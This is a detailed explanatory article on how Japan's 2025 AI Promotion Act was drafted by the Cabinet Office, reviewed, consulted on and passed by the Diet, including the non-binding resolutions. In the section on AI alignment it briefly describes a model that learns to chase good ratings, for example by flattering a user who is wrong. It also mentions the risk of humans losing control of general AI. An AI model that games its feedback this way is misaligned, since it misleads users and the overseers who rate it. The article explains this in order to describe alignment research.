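# How Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act was drafted and passed

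## What is the AI Promotion Act, and why did Japan decide to legislate?

The AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is Japan's first law specifically about artificial intelligence. The cabinet submitted the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June, when part of it took effect, and the rest followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. It is a framework law that sets goals and gives the government planning duties but contains no penalties.

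The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles in four chapters. Chapter I states the purpose and principles and assigns responsibilities to national and local government, research institutions, businesses and citizens. Chapter II sets out the national government's tasks, which include sharing computing facilities, training specialists, issuing guidelines and studying cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. Chapter III requires a government-wide AI Basic Plan. Chapter IV creates the AI Strategy Headquarters, which is led by the prime minister and includes all cabinet ministers.

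Most Japanese laws begin as government bills. A ministry usually convenes a panel of outside experts, with its own officials as secretariat, then drafts a bill from the panel's report. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, examines the wording and the cabinet approves the bill, which then goes through a committee and a full vote in each house of the Diet. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries under the prime minister, drafted the AI Promotion Act. The case for legislating took shape during the panel stage, which ended on 4 February 2025 when the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group issued a joint report, *中間とりまとめ* (Interim Report, 2025).

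### From guidelines to a question about law

Until then Japan had dealt with AI through voluntary documents. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Yusuke Iino, 2024), a presentation on the AI Guidelines for Business, traces these documents to guidelines for AI developers that the communications ministry issued in July 2017. The Cabinet Office later issued principles, and the communications and economy ministries issued further guidelines. In April 2024 those two ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business as a common text for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI. The Cabinet Office explained that "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force, was preferred because AI was changing in fast and complex ways and the government did not want to obstruct innovation.

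Japan took a similar approach in its diplomacy. As president of the G7 in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on common rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). That December, G7 leaders approved two voluntary texts, a set of guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. In May 2024 Japan launched a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that supported the Process, and at the end of that year the G7 agreed on a way for developers to report how they follow the code. These texts later gave the panels a ready-made standard for Japanese guidelines.

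The AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel on AI, wrote in May 2023 that AI needed "guardrails". A year later, a Cabinet Office paper on the approach to AI rules argued that innovation itself needed suitable guardrails. The paper's outline treated developers of high-risk AI separately from providers and users of such AI, and had further headings for false information, intellectual property infringement and AI prone to misuse.

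The Council discussed this paper on 22 May 2024, the day after the EU's AI Act cleared its final vote. The members backed it, according to the minutes, which do not name the speakers (AI Strategy Council, 2024). One supported using soft law as far as possible while considering legal regulation for high-risk AI, but added that people were still talking past each other about what "high-risk" meant and which rules would suit it. Another said that businesses should not have to operate in a legal grey area. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's AI project team had asked for a similar mix of soft law and "the minimum necessary hard law" in its *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (AI White Paper) that April. The Act that followed has no high-risk category, so the panels moved some way from this starting point over the next nine months.

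### Who sat on the panels

On 19 July 2024 the Council decided, by circulating papers, to set up the AI Institutional Study Group to consider what rules Japan needed, according to the minutes of its tenth meeting (2024). The group first met on 2 August. Jiji Press (2024) reported that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the members that the debate on the rules, "including whether legislation is needed", was starting that day. He gave them four principles: combine risk control with innovation, keep the rules flexible enough for fast-changing technology, follow international guidelines, and make sure the government buys and uses AI properly.

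Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both panels. The study group's deputy chair was Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in February 2024 to work on methods for evaluating AI safety. The Council had eight members: four academics, a lawyer, and the heads of Sony Research, the cloud company Sakura Internet and Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. The study group had 14 members, including Matsuo and Murakami. The others were four academics, two lawyers, three people from business associations (including the big-business federation Keidanren), two from Fujitsu and the telecoms company NTT, and one consumer representative, Yuka Kakinuma. The group's terms of reference (2024) closed its meetings in principle and made the Cabinet Office its secretariat.

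The group held seven meetings. At three of them, between 23 August and 12 September, it heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies, including Google, Microsoft Japan, Meta, the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks and the city of Kobe. None was an organisation of artists or authors, which later became a grievance. The group did not meet again until 26 December, when the secretariat presented a draft report. Members had an hour to consider it that morning, followed by a half-hour joint session with the Council at the prime minister's office.

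### The reasoning of the Interim Report

The panels started from Japan's existing laws. They listed 14 kinds of risk in a table, with the main statutes that apply to each. Deepfakes, for example, can fall under defamation, fraud and child pornography law, and a faulty self-driving car under vehicle safety and product liability law. To show that these laws work in practice, the Interim Report mentions criminal cases, including one about a person who used generative AI to write a computer virus. The only risk listed without a statute is that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. The table does not measure how well each law works. Even when a statute applies, a victim may be unable to identify the culprit or afford a lawsuit.

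The panels then compared ways of closing any remaining gaps. Penalties let the authorities enforce compliance, but the panels argued that they can hold a field back and that the state must define a punishable duty precisely, which takes time and makes the rule hard to change. Guidelines can be changed quickly but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. A third option, between these two, was a law that set out businesses' duties without penalties for breaching them. The panels thought that making a duty law would in itself put some pressure on both Japanese and foreign companies to comply.

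The panels also argued that a new regulation might make Japanese companies more hesitant over research and products than it required, because they are generally said to take legal compliance very seriously. The panels cited no evidence for this. The claim matters because the case for a law without penalties relies on much the same assumption, that companies that obey readily do not need the threat of a fine. In the later consultation, the electronics industry association JEITA objected that the character of domestic firms was the wrong premise, since foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. One panel member had raised a related doubt at the joint meeting on 26 December 2024, according to its minutes. Japan had helped to write the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, yet Japanese employers did not seem to follow them when they used AI in hiring.

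At the study group's session that morning, a member made a more practical argument against starting with penalties. According to the summary in the minutes (2024), the member said that everyone would then get caught up in the details of each duty, and that it was better to begin with something flexible and consider the next stage with experience. This argument leaves room for penalties later.

The panels concluded that the law should regulate only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work. Medical devices, vehicles and essential services would stay with the ministries that already supervised them. That left three jobs for which they thought the government needed a statute:

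- **Coordination.** AI cuts across nearly every ministry. A central body needed clear legal authority to draw up a strategy and to request cooperation from other parts of government.
- **Information.** The government was to issue guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and find out what AI companies were actually doing. It could not do this without their help, so it needed a legal basis for requesting it, from foreign companies too.
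- **Serious incidents.** When AI caused grave harm, or seemed likely to, the government should establish the facts, advise those involved and inform the public. This again depended on cooperation from companies.

All of this concerns what the government may do and ask for. A company that refuses to cooperate faces no sanction under the scheme. The panels relied on companies cooperating because they had a legal duty to do so.

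### The public consultation

At the joint meeting on 26 December, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, told his ministers to prepare a bill based on the draft report. The public consultation on that draft opened the next day and ran until 23 January 2025. The government had chosen its direction before the consultation opened, so the comments could mostly affect the wording.

The secretariat counted 4,557 comments in its summary of the consultation, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organisations. Many individuals wrote that existing law and guidelines were inadequate and asked for regulation with penalties, disclosure of developers' training data, and watermarks or similar measures against deepfakes. They also complained that the panels had left out the people whose work AI companies train on. Organisations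 mostly worried about the burden of government investigations and certification schemes, and asked for clear definitions and consistency with other countries' rules.

Some organisations were exceptions. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called for a duty to disclose training data. The telecoms company SoftBank warned that some foreign firms might decide the profits were worth the risk of penalties and move into grey areas, harming Japanese competitors. It asked for the same rules for foreign and Japanese companies.

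The secretariat replied to most comments that it had noted them for future policy. It did not make the changes requested by those who wanted penalties, but it responded by adding examples of what the government's guidelines might cover, such as reducing inappropriate output and supporting suitable transparency about training data. It also inserted the criminal cases to show that existing law already applied to misuse. The final text mentions that some other countries require labels on AI-generated content but does not recommend that Japan do so.

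Comments also led to two smaller edits to the December draft, *中間とりまとめ（案）*. The draft had listed no law for cases in which people become absorbed in conversations with AI and take their own lives. After a comment from an individual, the secretariat added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention. This framework law covers prevention policy and sets no rules for chatbot makers, so adding it did little to close the gap. The draft had also described the third option as a law "without regulation". An industry group, the AI Governance Association, found this unclear, and the phrase was changed to "without penalties".

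The secretariat told the panels on 4 February that the edits did not change the substance, according to the minutes of the final joint meeting (2025). One member said the state's duty to protect lives and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Nobody objected to the report, and the panels adopted it within the half-hour scheduled for the meeting.

### The figures behind the bill

The Cabinet Office summarized its case for the bill on one page, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*. The figures in it come from Stanford University's AI Index Report 2024, the communications ministry's 2024 white paper and a 2023 survey by the consultancy KPMG.

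| Measure | Japan | US | China | Germany | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7 billion | $67.2 billion | $7.8 billion | not given | Stanford |
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 46% | 56% | 35% | Communications ministry |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 47% | 85% | 84% | 73% | Communications ministry |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% | KPMG |
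| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% | KPMG |

The first three rows support promoting AI, and the last two support regulating it. The Cabinet Office used them together to justify one law with both aims. The choice of countries makes the case for regulation look slightly stronger. Japan has the highest demand for regulation of the four countries in the table, but it ranked around the middle of all 17 in the KPMG survey, as the Interim Report acknowledges. Its 13% on current rules, however, was the lowest of the 17.

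The Cabinet Office had argued in 2024 that guardrails encourage innovation, which would suggest that better rules make people more willing to use AI. The figures support this only loosely. China has the most confidence in its rules and the most users, but Germans trust their rules more than Americans do and use generative AI less. One individual who answered the consultation instead attributed Japan's low use to the public being well enough informed to know that AI was unreliable.

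## How did the Cabinet Office write the bill, and who was responsible?

Two ministers were in charge of the work in turn. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in 2025, was minister for science and technology and for economic security when the AI Institutional Study Group first met in August 2024. She left the cabinet on 1 October, when Ishiba succeeded Kishida as prime minister. Minoru Kiuchi took over both portfolios and was responsible for the bill from its earliest known draft until the Diet passed it.

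Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, had chaired the Liberal Democratic Party team that asked for "the minimum necessary hard law" in its 2024 White Paper. The Digital Agency, which he headed, already coordinated digital policy, so the drafters had to explain how the new work on AI would relate to the agency's. They argued that AI was only a small part of digital policy and that the agency's founding law needed no change.

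In a policy speech on 4 October 2024, Ishiba promised to make AI easier to develop and adopt, and to strengthen the government's central direction of AI policy. The drafters quoted this promise in a December 2024 paper to justify creating the AI Strategy Headquarters by statute. They had already planned such a body in a November paper that does not mention the speech, so it is unclear whether the promise prompted the idea or was only used to support it.

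The Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat drafted the bill. Shoji Watanabe, a director-general there, was the senior official for AI policy. The drafting papers have only the secretariat's name on their covers and do not show who wrote which clause.

### The papers for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau

The Cabinet Legislation Bureau examined the bill in several rounds. A lawyer named Yamanaka has posted online scans of four of the secretariat's papers for these rounds, with no note of how they were obtained. Three are titled *内閣法制局御説明資料* (Explanatory Material for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau) and date from November 2024, December 2024 and January 2025. The fourth is a set of replies to the Bureau's queries, dated 20 January 2025. The wording in the last two closely matches the Act, which is a good sign that the papers are genuine.

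The November draft already had the Act's 28 articles in four chapters, but left blank the names of the AI Basic Plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters. The secretariat added these names in December. In an outline attached to the December paper, it asked for a cabinet decision in late February 2025, and the cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February.

Much of the Bureau's work concerned consistency with older statutes. It asked, for instance, why the draft used several different phrases to link "promotion" with "measures". The secretariat counted the phrases used in existing laws. For "understanding and interest", for example, it found 13 provisions with one connecting phrase and two with another, and it chose the more common one. Other queries concerned the draft's meaning. The draft told citizens to deepen their understanding of the promotion of AI research and development, and the Bureau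 asked whether the drafters actually meant understanding of AI itself. The drafters agreed and changed Articles 8 and 15.

### Why the drafters wanted a new law

Two broad laws already covered parts of the field. The Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Act of 1995 deals with research and development, and the 2021 basic act on the digital society with the use of information technology, including AI, which it mentions by name.

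The secretariat told the Bureau that neither existing law was enough, mainly because AI was developing so quickly. Basic research, model development and public use happen almost at the same time, so the government needed to plan for all of them together, but each law covered only one end of the process. The secretariat also argued that AI was important to national security. Like rockets and satellite positioning, it has both civilian and military uses, so Japan needed to keep its own ability to develop it. Neither law had provisions on security.

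The government could in principle have closed both gaps by amending the older laws. The secretariat instead relied on precedent for a separate law. Japan had already passed narrower laws on cybersecurity, space, public and private data, and health research, each in a field that a broad basic law covered.

### The 2014 health law as a model

The drafters modeled the bill on one of these precedents, the health and medical strategy law of 2014. That law promotes medical research and new health industries, and like the AI bill it covers everything from basic research to practical use. The secretariat set the two texts side by side and told the Bureau that the bill's provisions drew on the 2014 law. Some articles are nearly identical apart from the subject. Both laws also follow the same order, from principles and responsibilities to a list of government tasks, a national plan or strategy, and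 a headquarters under the prime minister.

The drafters left out the parts of the health law specific to medicine. That law, for instance, requires a separate research plan built around the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, which the government set up at the same time. The AI bill had no new agency to provide for. The drafters added an article on international cooperation and a commitment to use AI in government offices. They also gave citizens a responsibility, citing a 2018 law on adapting to climate change.

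The Act's form partly reflects the health law on which the bill was modelled. That law organises research and industrial policy and has no chapter of penalties, so the bill started without one. The panels debated whether to add penalties, but the secretariat's papers to the Bureau do not discuss the question.

The November and December drafts required the government to consider basic research when it promoted AI, but the January draft omits this clause. In the January notes, the secretariat wrote that it still wished to read the same idea into Article 11, partly because large American technology companies keep their basic research to themselves. Such notes are useful evidence of what the drafters meant, but the Diet did not vote on them.

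### What counts as AI (Article 2)

Article 2 defines "AI-related technology" as the technology needed to replace, by artificial means, the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement. The definition also covers technology for information systems that use that technology to process an input and output the result.

The drafters adapted the wording from laws on self-driving vehicles and "smart" farming, which describe machines that take over a driver's or farmer's abilities. They made three adjustments:

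- They wrote "inference" where the vehicle law has "prediction", because AI does more than predict future states.
- They added "intellectual" to leave out the work of the five senses.
- They did not tie the definition to a particular task, because they mainly had general-purpose AI in mind.

A 2016 law on public and private data already defined AI in terms of "intellectual functions" such as learning and inference. The secretariat rejected that definition as too unclear about what those functions were.

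The second part of the definition is very broad. According to the notes, it includes chips that speed up training, methods for cleaning data, and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The Bureau asked whether output was distinctive enough to belong in the definition. The secretariat replied that watermarks and "guardrails" against inappropriate output were essential to the proper use of AI, and that AI could produce anything from pictures to control signals for robots. The wording did not change, so the technology that the Act tells the government to promote includes tools for making AI safer.

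### Harm and Japan's "leading role" (Article 3)

Article 3 sets out the Act's principles. In the November draft of its paragraph on harm, the drafters wrote that AI developed or used for an improper purpose or by an inappropriate method could infringe people's rights or interests. They therefore made transparent and proper methods an aim of promoting AI. By January they had added criminal use, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples, and had replaced the general aim with a requirement for measures to ensure proper development and use, including measures for transparency.

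The January notes illustrate what the drafters meant by improper purposes and inappropriate methods:

| | Improper purpose | Inappropriate method |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Training a model on virus-writing data to support cyberattacks | Knowingly leaving a pirate site in the training data and failing to prevent output that resembles existing works |
| Use | Generating another person's voice for fraud | Entering customers' data or trade secrets without checking who will receive them |

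The copyright example covers only a developer who knows that a site hosts pirated works and also neglects to control the output. The examples do not include training on lawfully published works without the author's consent, which is a central complaint of many artists.

The secretariat argued that controlling such harms would also help AI spread. It cited a 2024 survey by the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a think tank, in which more than half of those who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, gave concerns such as accuracy, safety or privacy as a reason. In a poll published by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, about 80% of people who had used generative AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not used it felt more anxiety. The poll fits the argument but does not show that a law would reduce the anxiety, because people who try AI may become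 less worried through using it, or may have been less worried to begin with.

The same article originally declared that Japan "shall play a leading role" in international cooperation on AI. The Bureau objected that this depended on other countries and that Japan could hardly achieve it alone. The secretariat answered that a leading role had long been government policy, citing the economic policy guidelines the cabinet had adopted in June 2024. It still changed the text, and under the Act Japan "shall endeavour" to play such a role.

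### Why businesses "must" cooperate (Article 7)

Under Article 7, businesses that use AI must make an effort to use it actively to become more efficient and create new industries. The duty to work with national and local government measures is firmer, since the article says businesses "must cooperate" with them. This wording is stricter than the health law on which the drafters relied, and the difference was already in the November draft.

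| Duty to cooperate with government measures | 2014 health law | AI bill, November 2024 | AI bill, January 2025, and the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutions | none | must cooperate | endeavour to cooperate |
| Businesses | must endeavour to cooperate | must cooperate | must cooperate |
| Citizens | none | must endeavour to cooperate | endeavour to cooperate |

In January, the drafters relaxed the duty for research institutions and added a paragraph on respecting the independence of university researchers. Private AI developers gained little from this, because the January draft no longer named them among the research institutions, as the November draft had. It also widened the definition of an AI-using business to include anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, so a company that sells access to its own model still "must" cooperate.

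The Bureau asked the secretariat to explain why it had used the word. In the January notes, the secretariat had written that businesses were the essential link between research and society. In its reply of 20 January, it argued instead that these businesses may have a responsibility to help the government ensure that people use AI properly, because AI can contribute to crime, data leaks and copyright infringement, and the businesses expect to profit from using it.

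This reasoning supports a duty to cooperate only with measures for the proper use of AI, whereas Article 7 covers every measure that national and local governments take under the Act, including those that simply promote AI. The notes do not describe what would count as a failure to cooperate, and the article has no sanction. The wording still mattered because the panels wanted a legal basis for asking companies for information, which Article 7 supplies.

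### Guidelines without force (Article 13)

Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in line with international norms and take other steps to ensure that people develop and use AI properly. In November and December, the drafters wrote that the government would ask everyone concerned to comply with the guidelines. In January, they instead described guidelines that had no coercive force and would help each party make reasonable choices. They explained that existing international norms did not necessarily require countries to impose binding rules on their people, so voluntary guidelines were acceptable.

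The draft article never contained a duty to comply, and a government can ask companies to follow guidelines that have no legal force. Only the explanation to the Bureau changed, becoming more explicit about the article's limits. The corresponding article in the health law is firmer, as it requires the government to take steps so that researchers and businesses comply with laws and official research guidelines. The drafters had that text beside their own but did not carry over the word "comply".

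In January, the drafters also removed "transparency" from the title and text of Article 13, which covers guidelines and now mentions only proper development and use. Transparency remained in Article 3 as a general principle.

The Bureau also asked whether the word "norms" could apply to the texts of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the secretariat had given as examples. The secretariat pointed out that the Japanese title of the code of conduct contains the word. It also found that the government's commentary on the 2021 digital law counted the OECD's AI principles as international norms, and confirmed with the foreign ministry that the principles were not legally binding. The term in Article 13 therefore includes voluntary agreements, treaties such as those on intellectual property, and any norms that countries agree on in future.

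### Investigation and guidance (Article 16)

Article 16 is the closest thing in the Act to a power of investigation. It directs the government to collect information about AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. The government then gives guidance, advice and information based on its findings.

The November draft covered infringements connected with the use of AI. By January the article also covered research and development, so the government could examine how a company had trained a model as well as what a customer did with it. But the article became narrower in another way, because it now refers to cases where an infringement "has arisen" from an improper purpose or an inappropriate method. Under the November notes, the government would have investigated when there was merely a danger of infringement, and the Interim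 Report had called for it to act when grave harm seemed likely. The January notes still mention public warnings about cases that might infringe people's rights, and the article allows "other" research that helps to promote AI. The government can therefore investigate a case where no infringement has occurred, but it has to rely on that general wording.

The January notes give questionnaires to public bodies and businesses as an example of how to collect information under Article 16. The article does not let officials enter premises, demand documents under threat of a fine or order a company to withdraw a product. "Guidance" (指導) in Japanese administrative law is a request that the recipient may decline. An investigation under Article 16 depends on companies meeting their duty to cooperate under Article 7, or on other laws that give a ministry stronger powers.

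### The review clause

The November draft ended with a standard promise that the government would review how the law was working and take any measures it found necessary. In January the drafters added that the review should take account of international trends and other social and economic changes, following a similar clause in the Food Safety Basic Act of 2003. They did not want Japan to fall behind as other countries changed their policies.

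According to the January notes, the clause means that the government should consider its response, including new legislation, if risks that are not yet apparent emerge, or seem about to, after the law takes effect. The clause itself does not mention such risks or set a deadline for a review. The government can still propose stricter rules later, as the study group member who wanted to start with something flexible had suggested, but the clause does not require it to do so at any particular time.

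### Did the public consultation come too late?

The Cabinet Office had drafted a bill before the public consultation began and before Ishiba asked for one. The secretariat prepared its first known draft for the Bureau in November 2024, at least 26 days before the study group first saw a draft of its own report on 26 December. That same day, Ishiba told his ministers to prepare a bill based on the draft report. The public consultation opened on 27 December.

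That November text already had the main features of the final law: a plan, a headquarters, voluntary guidelines, a duty on businesses to cooperate and no penalties. The consultation therefore cannot have produced this design, and the later papers suggest that it did little to change the wording of the main articles. It closed on 23 January 2025, three days after the secretariat replied to the Bureau. The Act's Articles 2, 3, 7, 13 and 16 are in substance what the secretariat had by then, although the roughly five weeks left before the cabinet decision were enough time to change them.

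Early comments could still have influenced the January draft, for example by prompting the drafters to add copyright infringement and data leaks to Article 3. But the secretariat cited no comments in its January notes or its replies, and a Cabinet Office paper had already listed intellectual property infringement as a concern in May 2024. The change could also have come from the Bureau's own review.

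The early draft is weaker evidence of how much the panels influenced the bill. The study group had finished its hearings with companies and researchers by mid-September, and the Cabinet Office ran those meetings as its secretariat, so the drafters knew what the members and witnesses had said and may have written the bill from those discussions. The draft at the Bureau was also not a government decision, since the cabinet could have changed or dropped it until the end of February. But when people asked for penalties in the consultation on the report, a corresponding bill without penalties already existed, and the government had not published it.

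## What did the two houses debate, and what did they ask of the government?

The cabinet sent the bill first to the House of Representatives, the lower house. The Liberal Democrats and their coalition partner Komeito had won 215 of its 465 seats in the general election of October 2024, 18 short of a majority. The Constitutional Democrats, the largest opposition party, wrote in their *国会レポート2025* (Diet Report 2025) that Ishiba could no longer pass budgets or important bills there without help from other parties. In the House of Councillors, the upper house, the coalition kept its majority until the election of July 2025, after the bill had become law.

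The lower house's Cabinet Committee approved the bill on 18 April 2025, seven weeks after the cabinet submitted it, and the full house passed it on 24 April. The upper house took it up in a plenary session on 16 May. Its own Cabinet Committee adopted a supplementary resolution on 27 May, and the full house passed the bill the next day.

One official document seems to contradict these dates. The government's copy of the lower house committee's supplementary resolution is dated 24 April. But committees normally adopt such a resolution straight after approving the bill, and *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), in the Communist Party's English-language outlet Japan Press Weekly, had already reported on 20 April that the committee had voted. The government's copy probably carries the date of the plenary vote.

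### How the parties voted

In the lower house committee, the Liberal Democrats, Komeito, the Constitutional Democrats and the Japan Innovation Party voted for the bill, according to Japan Press Weekly. The Communists and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. The bill passed the upper house with the support of the same four parties and the Democratic Party for the People, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025).

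The government therefore had more votes than it needed. The Constitutional Democrats, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People each had enough lower house seats to give the coalition a majority. None of them could have blocked the bill alone, so each had less bargaining power than the election result might suggest.

The Constitutional Democrats thought the bill dealt poorly with risks. They wrote in their report, for example, that it did not state the principle that people should be at the centre of AI development and use, and that it had no explicit measures against sexual deepfakes, including child pornography. They still voted for the bill, together with a supplementary resolution on these and other points.

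In the same session, the party won changes to the text of several other government bills. The cyber defence bills, for instance, gained a statement that the government must not unduly restrict the constitutionally protected secrecy of communications. For the AI bill, the party reports only the resolution, and the substance of the main articles stayed as the Cabinet Office had drafted it.

A committee adopts a supplementary resolution without a vote of the full house, and the resolution has no legal force. By custom, the responsible minister immediately replies that the government will respect its intent, and legislators can later ask what officials have done about it. The Constitutional Democrats thus got a political promise on the two points they had found missing from the bill.

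### The dispute over military use

The Communist legislator Tetsuya Shiokawa objected to Article 3 of the bill, which describes AI as important for national security. He told the lower house committee that Japan should ban the military use of AI.

His main example was a December 2023 agreement between Japan and the United States to research AI for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside next-generation fighter jets. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a defence contractor, had since presented a concept for such an aircraft that could carry offensive weapons. Masanori Kegoya, a deputy director-general at the defence ministry, replied that the ministry had not yet decided what the aircraft would be able to do.

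Shiokawa also pointed to an AI-piloted American drone that the US Air Force had designated a "fighter" that March. He said that its AI selected targets by itself, supposedly under rough human instructions. He argued that Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war, barred the country from jointly developing such weapons.

Kiuchi, the minister responsible for the bill, answered that the government had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. His answer did not exclude weapons that choose targets under human supervision, the case Shiokawa had raised. Shiokawa replied that the degree of autonomy was irrelevant and that the government should rule out military use altogether. Neither committee mentioned military use in its resolution.

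### The two supplementary resolutions

The lower house committee made 15 points and the upper house committee made 20. The upper house committee kept nearly all of the earlier text, split two of its points in two and added three new ones.

| Subject | Lower house committee | Upper house committee |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and AI alignment | Point 1 | Point 1, same text |
| Benefits as well as risks | Point 2 | Point 2, same text |
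| Public information and education about AI | Point 3 | Point 3, same text |
| Jobs and inequality | none | Point 4 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Point 4 | Point 5, with more help for victims and preventive education |
| Japanese-made AI | Point 5 | Points 6 and 8, with support for expansion abroad |
| Start-ups and fair competition | Point 6 | Point 7, same text |
| Data centres | none | Point 9 |
| Training specialists, and funding | Point 7 | Point 10, same text |
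| AI in public services and business | Point 8 | Point 11, with a warning about staff cuts |
| Technology that reduces AI's risks | none | Point 12 |
| Investigations and uncooperative companies | Point 9 | Points 13 and 14, with incident detection and foreign companies |
| Duplicate reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process | Point 10 | Point 15, same text |
| Constant review of the Act, plan and guidelines | Point 11 | Point 16, same text |
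| Organisation of the AI Strategy Headquarters | Point 12 | Point 17, nearly the same text |
| Expert panel for the Headquarters | Point 13 | Point 18, same text |
| Regulation of new risks | Point 14 | Point 19, same text |
| Intellectual property and publicity rights | Point 15 | Point 20, with more emphasis on rights holders |

The introductory sentences also differ slightly. The lower house committee told the government to bear its points in mind when applying the law, while the upper house committee told it to take appropriate measures on them. Both committees mostly asked the government only to promote, consider or study something, and they set no deadlines.

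### Companies that ignore the government

The parties that passed the bill accepted the Interim Report's case against penalties, but with a reservation about companies that refuse to cooperate.

The reservation is in point 9 of the lower house resolution. The committee first asked officials to protect companies' trade secrets when investigating or giving guidance, and not to demand too much work or disclosure. It then asked the government to study "effective measures" against companies that do not follow guidance or advice on matters that could create serious risks, and to act on the results. The committee did not define these measures, which could range from publishing a company's name to issuing an order backed by a fine.

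The upper house committee went further in point 14 of its resolution. It dropped the restriction to serious risks, extended the request to foreign companies, and asked for closer international cooperation in dealing with them. The committee evidently shared SoftBank's worry that foreign firms might not comply, but it let the government decide how to address this. In November 2026, the government outlined an amendment with penalties.

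Some press coverage made the original Act sound stronger than it is. The Japan News wrote that the government could disclose the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous activities, and The Japan Times described a provision for naming malicious businesses. Article 16 does not mention naming anyone, though officials could rely on its general wording to publish a name. The threat of publicity would probably deter a well-known company more than an anonymous seller of illegal images, who would have little to lose.

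### Alignment, benefits and new risks

Both committees began by asking the government to treat human dignity as a basic premise of AI development and use, in keeping with its own 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, and to promote research based on "AI alignment". They described alignment as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims.

Alignment is a research problem because developers cannot write a rule for every behaviour they want. They instead train a model on examples and feedback, and it may learn to do what earns a good rating even when that isn't what people need, for instance by flattering a user who is wrong. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent, detect and correct such failures. Their work is relevant to the danger that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence, the only danger for which the Interim Report had listed no statute.

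The Act does not mention alignment, but its articles on research are broad enough for the government to fund work on it. The committees did not suggest a budget or an institution for this research, and they did not ask companies to show that a model was aligned before releasing it. They also did not say whose ethics and values should count when people disagree. The clause was a partial success for the Constitutional Democrats, who had wanted a human-centred principle in the law, because it refers the government back to a document it already had.

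In point 2, the committees asked the government to fully consider the benefits of wider AI use in Japan, as well as minimising risks, when it writes the AI Basic Plan and the guidelines. They did not say how to compare the two. Since they had called human dignity a basic premise, they presumably meant that benefits could not outweigh it, but they did not say so explicitly.

The two committees also said the government should consider regulation if a new risk materialises that existing laws and guidelines cannot easily handle. The regulation would follow a "risk-based approach", in which rules become stricter as the risk increases. Separate treatment of high-risk AI, which the Cabinet Office had considered in May 2024, thus became a possible next step again.

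The condition for taking that step is that the risk has already materialised. The drafters' January notes on the review clause had also included risks that seemed about to emerge. The difference matters most for a danger that could do grave harm the first time it occurs, since a rule written afterwards would come too late. In point 14, the upper house committee partly made up for this by asking the government to gather information quickly from companies and users, share it routinely, and build a system for detecting accidents or signs that one might happen.

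### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfake pornography puts a real person's likeness into a fabricated sexual image or video. Both committees singled out material made with images of children. The lower house committee asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly, protect victims and step up its requests to website operators to delete illegal material. It also asked the government to study how to make these efforts more effective and to act on the results.

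This stayed close to the panels' view that existing law already covered most harms from AI. The committee did not propose a new offence, and it mentioned requests to delete material, which a website operator may be able to refuse. The Constitutional Democrats had criticised the bill for lacking explicit measures on the subject, and the resolution did not change that.

The upper house committee added education to prevent such abuse, and asked the government to make filing criminal complaints less of a burden for victims. Defamation is one of the offences the panels had listed for deepfakes, and in Japan prosecutors can bring a defamation case only if the victim files a complaint. Victims who find this too painful or difficult therefore get no help from the offence, even when it clearly applies.

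### Creators, workers and Japanese-made AI

On intellectual property, the lower house committee asked the government to study how to respond when the use of AI infringes rights, including the right of publicity, which lets celebrities control the commercial use of their name and image. It asked the government to look at what other countries were considering and to prepare legislation if necessary. The upper house committee added that the government should take particular care to protect rights holders.

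This went further than the Interim Report by expressly mentioning new legislation on the subject. But neither committee's point on intellectual property mentions disclosing training data or asking artists for consent. The upper house committee came closest in point 12, where it asked the government to encourage businesses that use AI to be transparent and prevent inappropriate output. In the same point, it also asked for more research on technology to counter discrimination and false information.

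Only the upper house committee dealt with jobs. It noted fears that AI would replace workers and widen economic inequality, and asked the government to analyse the effects on employment and industry, support new businesses and promote retraining. In point 11 it also asked the government to take care that efficiency gains did not lead to hasty staff cuts. This is hard to reconcile with Article 7, under which businesses should try to become more efficient by actively using AI. The committee did not say how a company should become more efficient without employing fewer people, and the Act gives the government no power to stop layoffs.

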